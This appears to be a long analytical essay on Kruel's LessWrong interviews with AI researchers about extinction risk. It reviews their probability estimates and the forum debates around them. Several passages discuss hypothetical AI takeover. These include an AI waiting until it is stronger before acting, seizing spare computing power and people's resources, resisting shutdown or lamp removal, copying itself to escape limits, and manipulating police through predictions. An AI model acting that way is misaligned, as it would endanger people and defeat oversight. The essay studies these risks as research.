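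Carrier thought type (a) was probable or even inevitable. He expected it to cause some deaths or other catastrophes, but thought people would quickly prevail, as they had after the Titanic. He considered type (b) very improbable because AI depends on power grids, on servers that people can bomb and on an internet they can shut down. An AI that tried to build its own power supply, factories and robots would need a lot of time, and people would notice. He thought that by the time any AI had all this, people would probably be turning into machines themselves.

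A probability of 10^-20 is one in a hundred billion billion, lower than the chance of a fair coin coming up heads 66 times in a row. Carrier meant his figure for type (a) to cover all future time. He argued that an AI that doesn't kill everyone at its first opportunity becomes rapidly less likely to do so later, so the total probability has a limit. But that limit need not be small, and an AI might have good reason to wait until it was stronger.

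One reader called some of the probabilities "wildly overconfident". Another suspected "fancy footwork based on definitions", because Carrier had described type (a) as the kind that people defeat. If that is the definition, the chance that humans lose to type (a) may well be minute.

This explains the second row of the table, but not the fourth. The claim that nobody will ever build an AI that people can't switch off is a forecast about engineering and human vigilance, not something true by definition. Carrier needed to be almost perfectly certain of his own argument to put the chance of error at 10^-20. Suppose the argument about infrastructure has a one in a million chance of containing a mistake, and that if it does, there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody builds a type (b) AI. The probability is already one in a billion, which is a hundred billion times his upper limit.

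Some of his own answers also suggest the opposite. He thought Siri, Apple's voice assistant, might have as much as a 1% chance of becoming an AGI within ten years unless somebody limited it, and he worried that it could become sentient while nobody was managing it closely. This is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that people would notice a dangerous AI in time. He also expected self-improvement to be slow at first only because making and debugging new hardware took so long. If AGI first arrived fifty years later, when cheap automation could do all this in a single room, he gave it over a 90% chance of becoming massively superhuman within days. Such an AI would depend much less on other people's factories.

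Carrier's confidence had also bothered a commenter in another LessWrong thread, *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*. The commenter objected to his claim that quantum mechanics sets limits no technology could ever overcome, compared it to Lord Kelvin's confident pronouncements, and remarked that Carrier was a historian, not a physicist.

In the comments under the interview, readers also argued about his view that comets, asteroids, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes were all far more likely to end humanity than anything people might do. One thought nuclear war alone should have put the risk of man-made extinction above 10% for most of the Cold War. Another replied that nuclear war is not the same as extinction, and that even the scientists who had recently modelled nuclear winter thought it very unlikely to kill everyone. The second reader still expected nuclear weapons to pose a greater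 extinction risk than natural disasters over the next century. This reader also doubted that anyone could seriously put the chance that future bioweapons programmes would find a set of germs able to kill everyone below one in a billion.

Carrier's tiny number had little effect on what he wanted done. He thought AI was almost certain to cause ordinary harm, and that this deserved full attention however it ranked against other dangers. He suggested that Apple pay one expert about $250,000 a year to monitor Siri, with real power to impose safeguards. Like Legg, he doubted that anyone could do much to make AGI safe before it existed. He compared the task to making a ship safe without ever having built one or knowing the laws of buoyancy.

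### Michael Littman and the need for experiments

Littman, then at Rutgers University, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. He first revised the formula in the extinction question to specify extinction caused by the AI, then answered "epsilon", mathematicians' shorthand for an arbitrarily small positive number. He thought that if society did collapse, the cause would be human stupidity rather than clever machines.

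He drew on his own field to argue against rapid self-improvement. He didn't believe that a machine could make itself much more intelligent by introspection, even superhuman introspection, because intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. A simulation can suggest solutions, but it only approximates the world, so it can't replace real tests. More computing power won't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month. He therefore put the probability at essentially zero for hours or days and 1% for five years, which would at least leave time for some experiments.

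The post drew 88 comments, the most of any on Gyrodiot's list. Littman's argument is a good one for tasks where nobody has an accurate simulator, such as medicine or running a company. It is weaker for tasks where a computer can test the results without outside experiments. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and overtook the best existing chess program within hours. Much of mathematics and programming is similar, because a machine can check a formal proof or time a piece of code. A self-improving AI would presumably begin by looking for better algorithms, and it could test many of those on itself, but it would still need a laboratory to find out whether they also made it better at biology.

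### Abram Demski's five factors

Kruel interviewed Demski because a LessWrong reader, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, was alarmed that he "still got paid to help design a self-improving AGI". The reader admired Demski's comments on the forum. Demski was a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. He gave 2017, 2027 and 2062 as his dates for human-level AI, but said he had doubled and halved them within minutes while thinking about it.

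He received the same wording as Carrier and saw the same trouble with it. Systems that modify themselves without any proof of safety already existed and had done little harm, so he assumed that Kruel also meant "roughly human-level". He then listed five conditions under which he thought extinction quite likely, and gave each a rough probability:

| Condition | How likely he called it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
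| #0: The AI is autonomous, with long-term goals | "somewhat low" | 0.1 |
| #1: It is not socialised | "somewhat low" | 0.1 |
| #2: It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | "fairly high" | 0.9 |
| #3: It has a goal that implies human extinction | "difficult to estimate" | 0.5 |
| #4: It has no similarly capable peers | "somewhat low" | 0.1 |

The product is 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. The post first gave 0.000045 because its arithmetic had six factors for five conditions. A reader spotted an extra 0.1 between the 0.9 and the 0.5, and Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, corrected it. Demski's verbal descriptions support the correction. With that 0.1 removed, the three conditions he called "somewhat low" each get 0.1, and the one he found difficult to estimate gets 0.5. Removing the last 0.1 instead would give the same product, but one of the three "somewhat low" conditions would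 get 0.5.

He thought socialisation mattered because people would punish an AI for antisocial behaviour, and a machine able to change itself would tend to respond. He admitted that this wouldn't work on every design, since many engineers would deliberately make the goals rigid. Computing power mattered because an AI of human ability would almost certainly fail to exterminate people even if told to. A somewhat cleverer one could often get what it wanted by cooperating, but a vastly cleverer one would have less need to. A machine that was human-level on one computer might become vastly cleverer with even a small fraction of the world's computers. He expected the first such AI to have peers soon, because software is easy to copy.

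The product is the probability that all five conditions hold, so it isn't yet a probability of extinction. To get that, one has to add up two parts:

P(extinction) = P(all five) × P(extinction | all five) + P(not all five) × P(extinction | not all five)

Demski called the second factor "quite high, though not 1" and left it out, which makes his figure for this path slightly too high. He also left out the second part, which could matter far more because it covers more than 99.9% of cases. If extinction had even a 1% chance in those cases, the total would be about 1%, over twenty times his product. He knew that he had described "a fairly narrow scenario" and rounded up to 0.001 to allow for others. That leaves 0.00055 for all the other paths together, slightly more than the 0.00045 he calculated for this one.

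His own answer includes one of those other paths. If the AI does have peers, he wrote, condition #3 becomes that most such systems have goals that are bad for humans. The first three factors, multiplied by a 90% chance of peers, give 0.0081. For this path to fit within 0.00055, the chance that most of the AIs have such goals must be below about 7%, even if no other path adds any risk. He had a reason to expect a low figure, since many different AIs with different goals might find it easier to cooperate with people than with each other. But he had put the chance of a single AI having such a goal at 50%, and if the AIs' goals came from a shared design, the chance that most of them had bad goals could be nearly as high.

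Multiplying the factors is also correct only if each one takes the earlier ones into account. Demski said that an AI with many peers was more likely to be socialised, so an unsocialised AI is more likely than others to be alone. If half of the unsocialised AIs were alone instead of a tenth, the product would be five times as large.

Demski also saw a more basic problem. In an addendum to the interview, he wrote that he had listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them together, which made it smaller and smaller, and that perhaps he had found so many because he was looking for them. AI Impacts has since compared the ways people estimate AI risk, and finds that they most often break a model into components, as Demski did, while others add up separate scenarios. Adding scenarios biases the estimate upward, because someone who looks hard enough for ways to die will keep finding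 more.

Demski had tried to estimate the risk before. Some years earlier he had emailed Yudkowsky, hoping to work with him on logic. On the phone Yudkowsky explained the danger of AI and asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, and that ended the collaboration. Afterwards he tried to prove to himself that he was being rational. In a 2009 blog post, *Risk Estimate*, he listed four estimates he thought essential. They included the growth of computing power and how intelligent AI would be on given hardware, drawn as a curve over time that could show an explosion. The numbers he then produced "just barely" favored continuing to work on AI, and only until a certain date. His 2012 estimate of the risk was much lower, although he said he had tried harder to refute the danger in 2009. He attributed the earlier result to anchoring, since he had started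 by assuming that AI was terribly risky and reduced the figure from there.

Some readers of the interview thought he was still too relaxed, and one called it "pretty ridiculous" to rank AI below global warming. Another objected that an AI would find extra processing power everywhere, in neighbouring devices or even in people solving puzzles for it. A third reader thought this credited AI with magical powers. This reader argued that a hundred scientists and strategists sent back in time with machine guns could not easily destroy the Roman Empire, because the Romans would adapt and the ammunition would run out.

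### Slowing an AI down and stopping it

Four of the five expected something to slow a self-improving AI. Franklin named a long period of development, Littman experiments in the world, Carrier the manufacture of hardware and Demski processing power. Evidence could count against any of these claims. Demski's obstacle is the easiest to remove, and by his own estimates an unsocialised, autonomous AI would probably remove it. He put the chance of massively superhuman intelligence within five years at "very near zero" on fixed hardware, but at 90% for an AI that copied itself or otherwise got more computing power. In his factor for condition #2, he gave such an AI a 90% chance of getting that power, which implies about an 81% chance of it becoming massively superhuman within five years.

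The extinction answers depend on these models less than one might expect. Franklin's "tiny" was a judgement of general plausibility, and Schmidhuber, who had by far the most detailed theory of a self-improving machine, gave no estimate beyond the next few months. Littman's argument supports slow improvement, but that alone doesn't justify "epsilon", because an AI that needs twenty years of experiments could still end up far beyond human ability. Legg expected people to do much of the scaling up anyway.

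Carrier and Demski both thought that AI might improve very fast in the right circumstances, yet they gave some of the lowest probabilities of extinction. Carrier thought people would always be able to cut the power. Demski's figure was low mostly because of three factors of 0.1, which reflected his views that most AIs would have no long-term goals, that people would socialise them, and that they would have peers to take into account. Raising all three factors to 0.3 would increase his product from 0.00045 to about 0.012, without any change in his view of how fast an AI can improve itself.

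## The first two group posts of January 2012: near-zero answers and their reasons

In January 2012 Kruel began publishing several researchers' answers together in group posts. Seven people appear by name in the first two, and all had received the same wording of the extinction question as Carrier and Demski. None of them thought extinction at all likely, and only four gave a figure.

The first post has answers from Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico; Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland; and Pat Hayes, an AI researcher at the Florida institute IHMC. It also contains some anonymous replies. The second post has answers from Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, and the academic computer scientists Hector Levesque, David Plaisted and Peter Bentley.

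| Respondent | Extinction | Human-level AI (10%, 50%, 90% chance) | Massively superhuman within hours, days, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrer | Under 1% | 2032, 2052, 2072 | Under 1% |
| Finin | 0.001 | In 20, 100, 200 years | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.01 |
| Hayes | "Zero" | Not answerable | "Again, zero" |
| Nilsson | 0.01% this century | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 5%, 50%, 90% |
| Levesque | "Low" | "No idea" | "Good" |
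| Plaisted | No number | No idea | "A far out possibility" |
| Bentley | No number | Depends on the definition | "It won't happen" |

Rohrer called his answers "wild-ass guesses" and said he had no scientific basis for any of them. Hayes answered zero and added, "The whole idea is ludicrous." A literal probability of zero is an extreme claim, because no evidence could raise it. One reader suggested that people often say zero when they mean a tiny chance. Another replied that the size of a tiny chance can matter a lot when the harm is enormous, and that anyone who says "zero" is claiming the chance is small enough to ignore.

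Finin gave no reasons, but his low answer may come mainly from doubting that AI would quickly become massively superhuman. He put extinction at 1 in 1,000 and a jump to massively superhuman intelligence within five years at 1 in 100. If AI could kill everyone only after such a jump, these figures imply a 10% chance of extinction once the jump had happened, which is still a large risk. The 10% is too high if slower routes to extinction account for some of his 1 in 1,000. Nilsson thought the jump very likely and still gave a lower figure for extinction than Finin, so he must have had another reason for optimism.

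### Intelligence as a single scale

The Singularity Institute's argument, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) restated in a book chapter, begins with human-level AI. Hayes rejected the concept, writing that intelligence is too complex to read off a simple scale, as one can with sea level. He said machines had been superhuman in some ways for years and were subhuman, or just non-human, in others. A self-driving car, for example, would probably drive better than any person because its attention doesn't wander, but it wouldn't be an artificial human. Bentley agreed, calling human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase". He argued that every living species has had equally long to evolve and solves the problems of its own niche very well.

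Several readers answered that the danger doesn't depend on a general scale. One proposed counting an AI as human-level if it was about as good as people, perhaps unevenly, at programming, engineering and research. Another narrowed this to skill at improving its own source code. A machine could meet either condition and still be bad at small talk.

The Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, gave a fuller answer in *What is AGI?* (2013), which describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" made by joining the best specialised programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and its unevenness would resemble that of many people. But it might be unable to tackle a fairly arbitrary new problem or apply what it had learned in one field to another. For MIRI, those abilities make intelligence general, so the concept doesn't need a single scale.

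This refutes the claim that the question is meaningless. Hayes's example supports his critics, since a machine that can beat every driver without resembling a person might also beat every military planner without resembling one. But the reply doesn't show that the dangerous abilities will arrive together. If an AI becomes excellent at programming decades before it can run a factory or plan a military campaign, people will have decades to watch it and respond.

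### Learning and self-improvement

Hayes gave a separate reason for his second zero. He wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated useful self-modification, and that machine learning doesn't count because it leaves the program's learning engine unchanged. He thought learning makes a program better informed but no more intelligent, and that the same is true of people.

For most programs of the time this was accurate. A spam filter, for example, adjusts the weights it gives to words but never rewrites the procedure that adjusts them, however much mail it processes. Steve Rayhawk, a LessWrong reader, suspected that experience with such programs explained much of the experts' confidence. Many of them worked with designs so restricted that it would be silly to imagine one improving itself, and they might think of progress in AI only as better designs of that kind. He suggested asking respondents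 whether they knew the formal theories of ideal AI, such as AIXI and the Gödel machine.

Kruel put this to Hayes, who said he did know them. He considered them part of the background theory of computer science, with no direct relevance to AI practice, and did not expect them to produce any sudden leap. Some readers had treated "general AI" as a separate field with its own experts. Hayes wrote that it had achieved nothing so far, and he suspected that it existed only because most experts in actual AI found the "more hysterical" predictions implausible.

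So ignorance of the theories doesn't explain Hayes's view, and he has been largely right about their practical importance. The big advances of the following years came from neural networks, and Nilsson had told Kruel that researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng were on the right track. But Hayes's distinction between learning and self-improvement has a gap. People regularly write better learning engines, and an AI that had learned to program as well as they do could too, even if its own engine had stayed fixed while it learned. Levesque didn't think it would need to. He rated the chance of a rapid rise to superhuman ability as "good" simply because a human-level machine should be able to learn what people know more quickly than they can.

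A reader brought up Rutherford and the atomic bomb, as one had under Franklin's interview. Another recalled that Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had hoped to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms, and suggested that self-improving AI might be a similarly mistaken hope. Such examples are easy to find on either side. Nobody had demonstrated self-modification by 2012, which was a fair reason to expect it to be difficult, but not to put its probability at zero.

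### Machines without ambition

Hayes saw no need for provably friendly AI, because there was no reason to expect a machine to have "any emotional stance towards us", friendly or unfriendly. He thought it would not want power unless somebody deliberately built it to, and as far as he knew nobody was doing that. He asked readers to picture an "unworldly boffin" who wants to be left alone to think and answers whatever people ask, and he saw no inherent danger in such a machine.

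Readers objected to this more strongly than to anything else in the post. "Exactly, it doesn't care about humans," one wrote, adding that this should be terrifying. At the Singularity Institute, an "unfriendly" AI did not have to be hostile. Yudkowsky had described an AI that neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else. The boffin could be such an AI. When it gets a hard question, it will study and compute, and more computers would help. If it cares about nothing except the answer, the reader argued, it will take whatever resources it can reach, including those people need to live.

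This is a complete reply to what Hayes wrote. He had ruled out malice and ambition, but his critics needed only indifference combined with a goal and enough power. They still had to show that a question-answering machine would pursue answers in this way, and another reader doubted it. This reader pointed out that talk of software "wanting" something is a metaphor, and that a much better version of Watson or of the search tool Wolfram Alpha might answer questions intelligently without any tendency to change itself or the world. Such a program computes for a while and stops, without ranking the possible states of the world by how well they help it answer.

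The critics then moved to a weaker claim, that the answers themselves could be dangerous. Much of the danger in this version comes from the people asking the questions. Somebody might ask how to build advanced nanotechnology. Somebody might also ask who would commit a crime tomorrow, and get an answer that manipulated the police into letting the crime happen so that the prediction came true. The other reader thought a machine only as good as a human expert would be no serious risk to humanity, since human experts aren't. Someone replied that human experts are dangerous, and that unscrupulous experts whom anyone could copy would be far more dangerous.

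A second exchange concerned machines that do have goals, but modest ones. One reader imagined an AI that keeps the light on a street corner constant and therefore "might dislike" the Sun. An engineer replied that nobody would specify constant light, only light within a serviceable band. He was told that he had just sentenced humanity to extinction, because the AI would fear that people might switch the lamps off, or waste energy that it would need for lighting later. He answered with a more careful design, in which the AI maximises

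U = F(light at the detectors) − G(resources used).

F is flat across the acceptable band and counts only the next five years, while G rises at an increasing rate as the AI uses more resources. Such a machine might resist someone who tried to remove the lamps, and it might take precautions against asteroids, but only until a precaution used more resources than the light it protected was worth. It would have little reason to conquer the world to protect a street lamp, because that would take so many resources.

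A critic objected that the AI could build a copy of itself that ignored G. The engineer replied that the resources the copy used would also count, as long as "resources used" meant everything directed at the goal. He admitted that this would be hard to define in terms a machine could work with, but thought an AI clever enough to make such plans would already understand cause and effect well enough. The critic agreed that this sounded plausible if the definition covered copies, though the engineer conceded that even a very well-designed AI would be unacceptably dangerous if it maximised its goal without limit.

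This discussion, the most useful in either thread, suggests that a machine indifferent to people can be safe, which the first critics had denied, but only if its builders get certain details right. Hayes may therefore have been right that there is no *inherent* danger but wrong to answer zero, because the risk is zero only if every builder of a powerful AI gets those details right.

The critics' general argument came from Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help it achieve the goal. One reader thought that, apart from Nilsson, the respondents in the second post didn't seem to know this argument. Another complained that the paper contains no quantities. How much an AI gains from acquiring power depends, for instance, on how heavily it discounts the future and how much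 time it loses by improving itself instead of pursuing its goal. Without such quantities, the argument supports a tendency but gives little indication of how often that tendency would be fatal.

Hayes's remark that nobody was building ambitious machines has held up less well. By the end of 2024 companies were deploying "AI agents", systems that choose their own steps towards a goal. Few developers set out to make these systems seek power, but Omohundro argued that having a goal is enough to lead a system to do so.

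Bentley expected AI to be friendly for a different reason. He wrote that people are "the ultimate in killers", so intelligent computers would be very stupid to get in their way. This deterrence argument holds only while people would win. He thought the only danger was "stupid AI that is so bad that it kills us by accident", most likely because people had relied on it too much. His critics also expected people to die as a side effect, a similarity neither side noticed. But they expected the machine to be very good at achieving its goals, while Bentley assumed that such a machine would also have the sense not to kill anyone.

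### Safeguards and greater dangers

Plaisted sounded the most sympathetic of those who gave no figure. He had wondered about such questions for a long time and was surprised that people weren't more concerned. But he expected them to become worried enough about the misuse of intelligent computers to adopt safeguards, and he wasn't worried yet himself because the technical problems of AI seemed so hard.

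A forecast like this can undermine itself, because the safeguards depend on people being worried. Under the first group post, a reader said the experts' belief that everything would be fine was itself an existential risk if these experts were influential, which the reader doubted. Someone objected that reassuring and frightening answers can't both be reasons for alarm, since a result isn't evidence for a conclusion if the opposite result would support it too. That rule is correct, but the first reader hadn't broken it, having said that more worried answers would have been slightly encouraging.

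The objection to Plaisted's argument is good but only partial. Societies do often respond to dangers they ignored at first, and they needn't start decades ahead if the danger grows slowly. If it grows within days, which Nilsson thought as likely as not, they have to be ready beforehand. Plaisted himself raised a further difficulty when he said that people would have to understand robots well enough to be sure they couldn't get around the ethical system he wanted built into them. He also thought awareness of the risks was probably too low. A reader of *QA with experts on risks from AI 3*, the third group post, later listed "It's going to be fine by default" among the experts' three popular responses and marked it as wrong, but Plaisted's version was more conditional.

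Nearly everybody named a greater danger than AI. Rohrer chose natural viruses and bacteria, and Plaisted nuclear or biological weapons. Hayes worried most about global warming, and Nilsson about terrorists with nuclear weapons. Levesque wrote that other causes of extinction were so much more probable that if humanity survived all of them, surviving AI would be "comparatively easy".

Levesque's ranking of AI below other dangers only sets an upper limit on its risk. If the other dangers together had a 20% chance of killing everyone and AI had a 5% chance, AI would be the smaller risk, but people who survived the other dangers would still face that 5%. Measures that protect people from a pandemic, such as vaccines and quarantine, would also do little against a hostile or indifferent machine.

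Some of the comparisons were also about harm rather than extinction. Hayes said he did not expect global warming to make humanity extinct, but that the present civilisation might not survive it. A terrorist with a nuclear bomb could kill many people but not everyone. One can consistently believe that both will do more damage this century than AI, and that AI is more likely than either to cause human extinction.

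### Nilsson's numbers

Nilsson also disliked the phrase "human-level", but he answered the question by replacing the phrase with something measurable. In a 2005 article, partly reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposed an "employment test" that measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary paid jobs machines can do acceptably. He took his examples, including roofer's helper, computer programmer, security guard, and marriage and family counselor, from an American list of jobs. The list had more than 1,500 entries, according to slides by Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. He told Kruel he saw a 90% chance that AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2100, and a 90% chance that such an AI would become superhuman within five years.

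Multiplying the two gives the probability that superhuman AI arrives more or less within the century:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Nilsson put extinction from AI at 0.01%, or 0.0001, for the same period. If that is his overall estimate, and if only superhuman AI could kill everyone, then

P(extinction | superhuman AI) = 0.0001 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.00012,

or roughly 1 in 8,000. If weaker AI accounts for part of the 0.01%, the result is even lower. Nilsson's dates also assume that no catastrophe halts progress. Allowing a 20% chance of such a catastrophe changes the result to about 1 in 6,500, which is still tiny.

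If he instead followed Kruel's formula, the 0.01% already assumes that the AI exists, so one shouldn't divide by the chance of its arrival. Dividing only by the chance of the step to superhuman ability gives 0.0001 ÷ 0.9, or about 1 in 9,000. The words "during the current century" fit an overall estimate slightly better, but the choice between the two readings hardly matters because Nilsson was so confident that the AI would arrive.

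The end-of-century cutoff doesn't explain the low figure either. Nilsson gave a 50% chance of reaching the 80% threshold by 2050, which implies a 45% chance of superhuman AI by about 2055. Even if the entire 0.01% came from those cases, the risk in them would be only about 1 in 4,500, with about 45 years left in the century.

One reader found the combination odd and wondered whether Nilsson thought that superintelligence alone wouldn't make an AI very powerful. Another defended him, arguing that an AI that does 80% of jobs is much more limited than a general intelligence, and that people who set out to automate production will build tools. In this reader's example, a supply robot would be designed to fill orders for paperclips, not to maximise the number in existence. Nilsson's wording partly supports this defence, because he said he was also using the employment test to measure *superhuman*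 intelligence. By "superhuman" he may have meant little more than better than people at most jobs, which is far short of what the Singularity Institute feared.

The first reader soon doubted the 80% figure, reasoning that if holding a door open counts as a job, existing computers might already do 80% of jobs, possibly even while switched off. Another pointed out that the result also depends on whether a job that employs one person counts as much as one that employs a million, and that the mix of jobs changes as machines take over some of them.

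The defence also fits badly with the 2005 article, where Nilsson argued for reaching the goal with general-purpose machines that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people do, rather than with special-purpose systems. MIRI leaned towards his employment test as its working definition of AGI, so the people most worried about the risk thought the test described what worried them. A machine that can learn to be a programmer, a manager and a salesperson has to pursue goals over long periods, because those jobs require it.

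Even if most such machines were only tools, the exceptions would matter. If there is a 10% chance that somebody builds a superhuman AI with open-ended goals of its own during the century, Nilsson's overall estimate of 0.01% implies that the AI would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Anyone defending his estimate has to believe either that almost nobody will build such an AI or that people would nearly always stop it.

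The Foresight Institute page contains an economic argument that might help him. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties with different relative strengths usually gain from trade, even if one is better at everything. The page therefore recommends building robots whose talents are distributed differently from ours, so that they still have reason to trade with us. But the law only shows that trading is usually better than not trading. It doesn't show that a much stronger party gains more by trading with people than by taking their land and energy, or that people would earn enough to live on.

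Nilsson warned that his answers might be hasty, and he may never have checked them against each other. Despite his low estimate, he called LessWrong's goals "extremely important", thought awareness of the risks was too low, and wanted slightly more spending on safety immediately and vastly more as AGI approached. His concern is consistent with a 0.01% risk of extinction, which meant 700,000 expected deaths among the 7 billion people then alive. A reader who admired his answers remarked that some people, especially AI researchers, would call 0.01% a small risk "and move right along".

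## The questions rewritten, and the answers that followed

Readers of the second group post commented almost as much on the questions as on the answers. Paul Christiano thought that some of the questions, especially the one about an AI improving itself within hours or days, would get few helpful replies and make Kruel look uninformed. He agreed that AI researchers' beliefs were worth knowing, but he feared that questions worded this way would mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. He advised Kruel to condense four of the questions into something less loaded and to think harder between batches of emails.

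Those four questions concerned extinction, provably friendly AI, other dangers and awareness of the risks. They all assumed a risk worth measuring, so a researcher who saw none had to reject the same idea four times. Peter Bentley more or less did, and one reader thought he sounded like a climate scientist answering a climate change denier.

This reader hoped that Steve Rayhawk's extra question, about formal theories such as AIXI, would mark Kruel as an insider if he asked it first. Others doubted it would, because even open-minded machine learning researchers thought AIXI was silly. The reader worried that experts talk differently to journalists than to colleagues, and tell journalists whatever will leave the public with the right belief, in this case that nobody should panic and the field needs more funding. If so, this affects the whole series, because everyone was writing for publication.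 Rayhawk admitted that his question might be leading and that a scientific survey would have to control for including it. Kruel tried it on several people but left it out of his final set.

The phrase "human-level" caused the most trouble. One reader explained that well-informed people assume the questioner means a humanlike robot from science fiction, and criticise that. Kruel switched to "roughly as good as humans" in named fields. After the fourth post, another reader pointed out that this still required a machine to be about equal to people in several fields at once, which respondents rightly found odd, so Kruel added "or better" to make human ability the minimum.

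### Omohundro's argument and Kruel's doubts

One reader had noticed that few respondents seemed to know "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro's paper on why almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The reader thought respondents without that background were unlikely to give informative answers about extinction.

Kruel doubted that reading the paper would change the researchers' minds, because he took AI risk much more seriously than they did and still found the paper unconvincing. He called it "tautological" because anyone who assumes a machine that pushes every goal to its extreme and can improve itself explosively has already assumed the danger. A reader asked what was wrong with that premise, given that companies would probably want a machine that maximised their profits. Kruel replied that most researchers wanted tools, such as data-mining software, rather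 than machines with lasting goals of their own. If machines that could take over the planet were possible at all, he expected them to come at the end of a long chain of earlier designs, without a sudden leap.

"Tautological" is too strong. Omohundro's argument applies only to machines that choose actions by their effect on a goal, but it doesn't depend on explosive self-improvement, since a machine of fixed ability also has reason to avoid being switched off. Kruel was right that the argument doesn't cover other machines, and many of his respondents had those in mind.

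### Hurt feelings and an edit war

The respondents could read the comments too, and Kruel passed on some of their remarks. One respondent had enjoyed the discussion, but Kruel also relayed a half-joking threat not to post anything and a weary "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." A reader urged Kruel to discourage negative comments that only repeated standard LessWrong arguments. Under the third post, someone still mocked William Uther's remarks on automatic programming by observing that tools that turn a description into code already exist and are called compilers. Another reader was "sick of the complete lack of charity" towards people who almost certainly knew more about the technical questions than their critics. The first commenter said the remark had been a joke.

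The harshest critic, in a separate discussion, approved of asking outsiders for their views but said that Kruel didn't understand the Singularity Institute's claims and wrote in a style that looked "crankish". The critic could hardly imagine a better way to prejudice researchers than to send them a "wacky letter" full of absurd-sounding claims with no structure. Someone else agreed that some of the questions were "cringe-inducing" but valued the series because several answers were insightful.

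Kruel replied that he had consulted the institute several times about how to answer researchers. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had listed the interviews as useful work for volunteers. Kruel also cited his score of over 5,700 points from other users' votes as evidence that he understood the basic ideas. A user with 18,000 points answered that anybody could collect thousands by writing many comments with correct grammar. Kruel's best argument was that the alternatives were worse. He could tell researchers to read Yudkowsky's long series of essays, which they had no reason to do, or he could ask nobody and trust Yudkowsky, whose claims about AI he could not check.

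The quarrel reached LessWrong's wiki, where Kruel had created the page about the series. An editor added the words "unreflective, poorly thought-out" to the page. The editor's reason contains so many negatives that it is hard to follow, but it was roughly that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions likely to bring the subject into contempt. The next edit undid the change, citing the requests for help. Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, also cited these requests on the talk page, *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*.

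The charge of carelessness is unfair, since Kruel revised his questionnaire in public more often than most amateurs do. "Poorly thought-out" is a fairer description of the early versions, whose faults respondents kept pointing out. Christiano feared the emails would put researchers off, but nobody measured whether they did. Nils Nilsson later praised LessWrong's goals and Bentley called the discussion silly, though either might have felt the same before Kruel wrote to them.

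### The numbers in the third and fourth group posts

Eleven of the fifteen people in the third and fourth posts answered the rewritten questions. Three answered only or mainly the old ones. The fifteenth, Alan Bundy, a professor of AI at Edinburgh, answered neither set directly. He wrote that such questions made him want to address their implicit assumptions first. He had often been recruited to debate the worry about AI in public with Kevin Warwick, the cybernetics professor who had popularised it in Britain.

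| Respondent | Questions | Human-level AI (10%, 50%, 90% chance) | Vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei Wang | New | 2020, 2030, 2050 | Not convinced "at all" | Rejects "probability" |
| J. Storrs Hall | New | 2020, 2030, 2040 | Depends on when it starts | "unlikely but not inconceivable" |
| Paul Cohen | New | No dates | Quick, after a very hard first step | "near zero" |
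| William Uther | Mainly old | "I don't think this question is well specified" | Not likely | No number |
| Kevin Korb | New | 2050, 2200, 2500 | About 0% for a copied brain, otherwise hard to guess | No number |
| John Tromp | New | Not within 40 years | Needs "plenty of real-life interaction" | No number |
| Michael Dyer | New | About 2100 or later, no percentages | No answer | No number, but 100% for "loss of dominance" |
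| Peter Gacs | New | 90%: at least 80 more years | Rejects the "sci-fi scenario" | "near 1%" |
| Eray Özkural | New | 2025, 2030, 2045 | 10% for a thousandfold gain in speed | "I cannot give a probability" |
| Laurent Orseau | New | 2017, 2032, 2100 | Expects no "sudden explosion" | "pretty low", with precautions |
| Richard Loosemore | New | 2015, 2020, 2025 | "near certainty" | Rejects the premises |
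| Monica Anderson | New | 2020, 2026, 2034 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Leo Pape | Old | "at least several hundred years" | Doesn't know what it means | "not impossible" |
| Donald Loveland | Old | 50% in over 100 years, 90% in 200 | Unsure | "Ultimately 95%" |

Pape was a postdoc in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, which Schmidhuber had described as "almost there" with self-improving AI. Pape believed that real intelligence needs a body, and told Kruel to try his questions on roboticists. He would be impressed by robots that could beat professional footballers, though he thought it would be hard to find professionals willing to let metal robots tackle them.

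Cohen, who directed the School of Information at the University of Arizona, put the risk of extinction near zero "from where I sit today". He was "quite sure" that a machine able to read and understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months, but he thought building one was still far beyond anybody. He added that people seemed likely to ruin their universities through war and hostility to science before anyone could build such a machine. These are reasons to think that nobody will create the AI, but Kruel's formula was for the risk *given* that somebody does, and Cohen said almost nothing about that.

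Hall, who wrote a book on giving machines a conscience, could imagine extinction only if a military built AI into a doomsday device and another military called its bluff. He thought the best defence was for the rest of the world to become as smart as possible as fast as possible. In his view, self-improvement would have been out of reach for an AI built in 1970, when all the world's computers together might barely have run one human-equivalent program. It would be trivial for one built in 2050, when computing would be extremely cheap. Self-improvement would therefore be fairly easy for an AI built when Hall predicted.

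### Uther's research labs

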